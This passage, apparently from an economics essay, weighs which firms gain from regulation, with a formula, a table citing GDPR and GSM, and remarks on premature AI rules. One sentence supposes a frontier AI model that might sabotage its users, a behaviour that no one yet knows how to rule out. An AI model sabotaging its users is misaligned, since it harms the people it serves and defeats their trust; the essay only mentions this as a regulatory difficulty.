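For a single company, the balance is roughly

*gain = sales taken from rivals + new sales from trust + losses avoided − compliance cost − sales lost to delay*

Sales that companies take from one another cancel out across the industry. The industry as a whole gains only if a rule attracts new customers or prevents losses, such as when a disaster at one company frightens customers away from all of them. A rule can therefore be a clear advantage to one company and a cost to the industry.

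| Who gains | Conditions | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies | High fixed costs, no exemption for small rivals, steady enforcement | Google and Facebook after GDPR, mostly for a few months |
| Early compliers | Rivals later face the same rule and can't quickly copy the methods | Nokia and Ericsson with GSM |
| Suppliers of compliance tools | Customers are liable and can't easily do the work themselves | Privacy suppliers after GDPR |
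| The whole industry | The rule binds all the main rivals, and customers can see that it works | GSM, as a standard that enlarged the market |
| No company | The rule costs money without changing behaviour, or demands something nobody can yet do | Possible for vague or premature AI rules |

Meyers and de Streel stress the last of these. A very weak rule can create nothing but paperwork, and a strict one can't improve productivity if companies have no alternative technology to switch to. A frontier developer could be in that position if a law required proof that a very capable model would never sabotage its users, because no one yet knows how to prove that.

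Rules against misuse may also leave every company worse off, even when they work well, because most of the people they protect are not customers.
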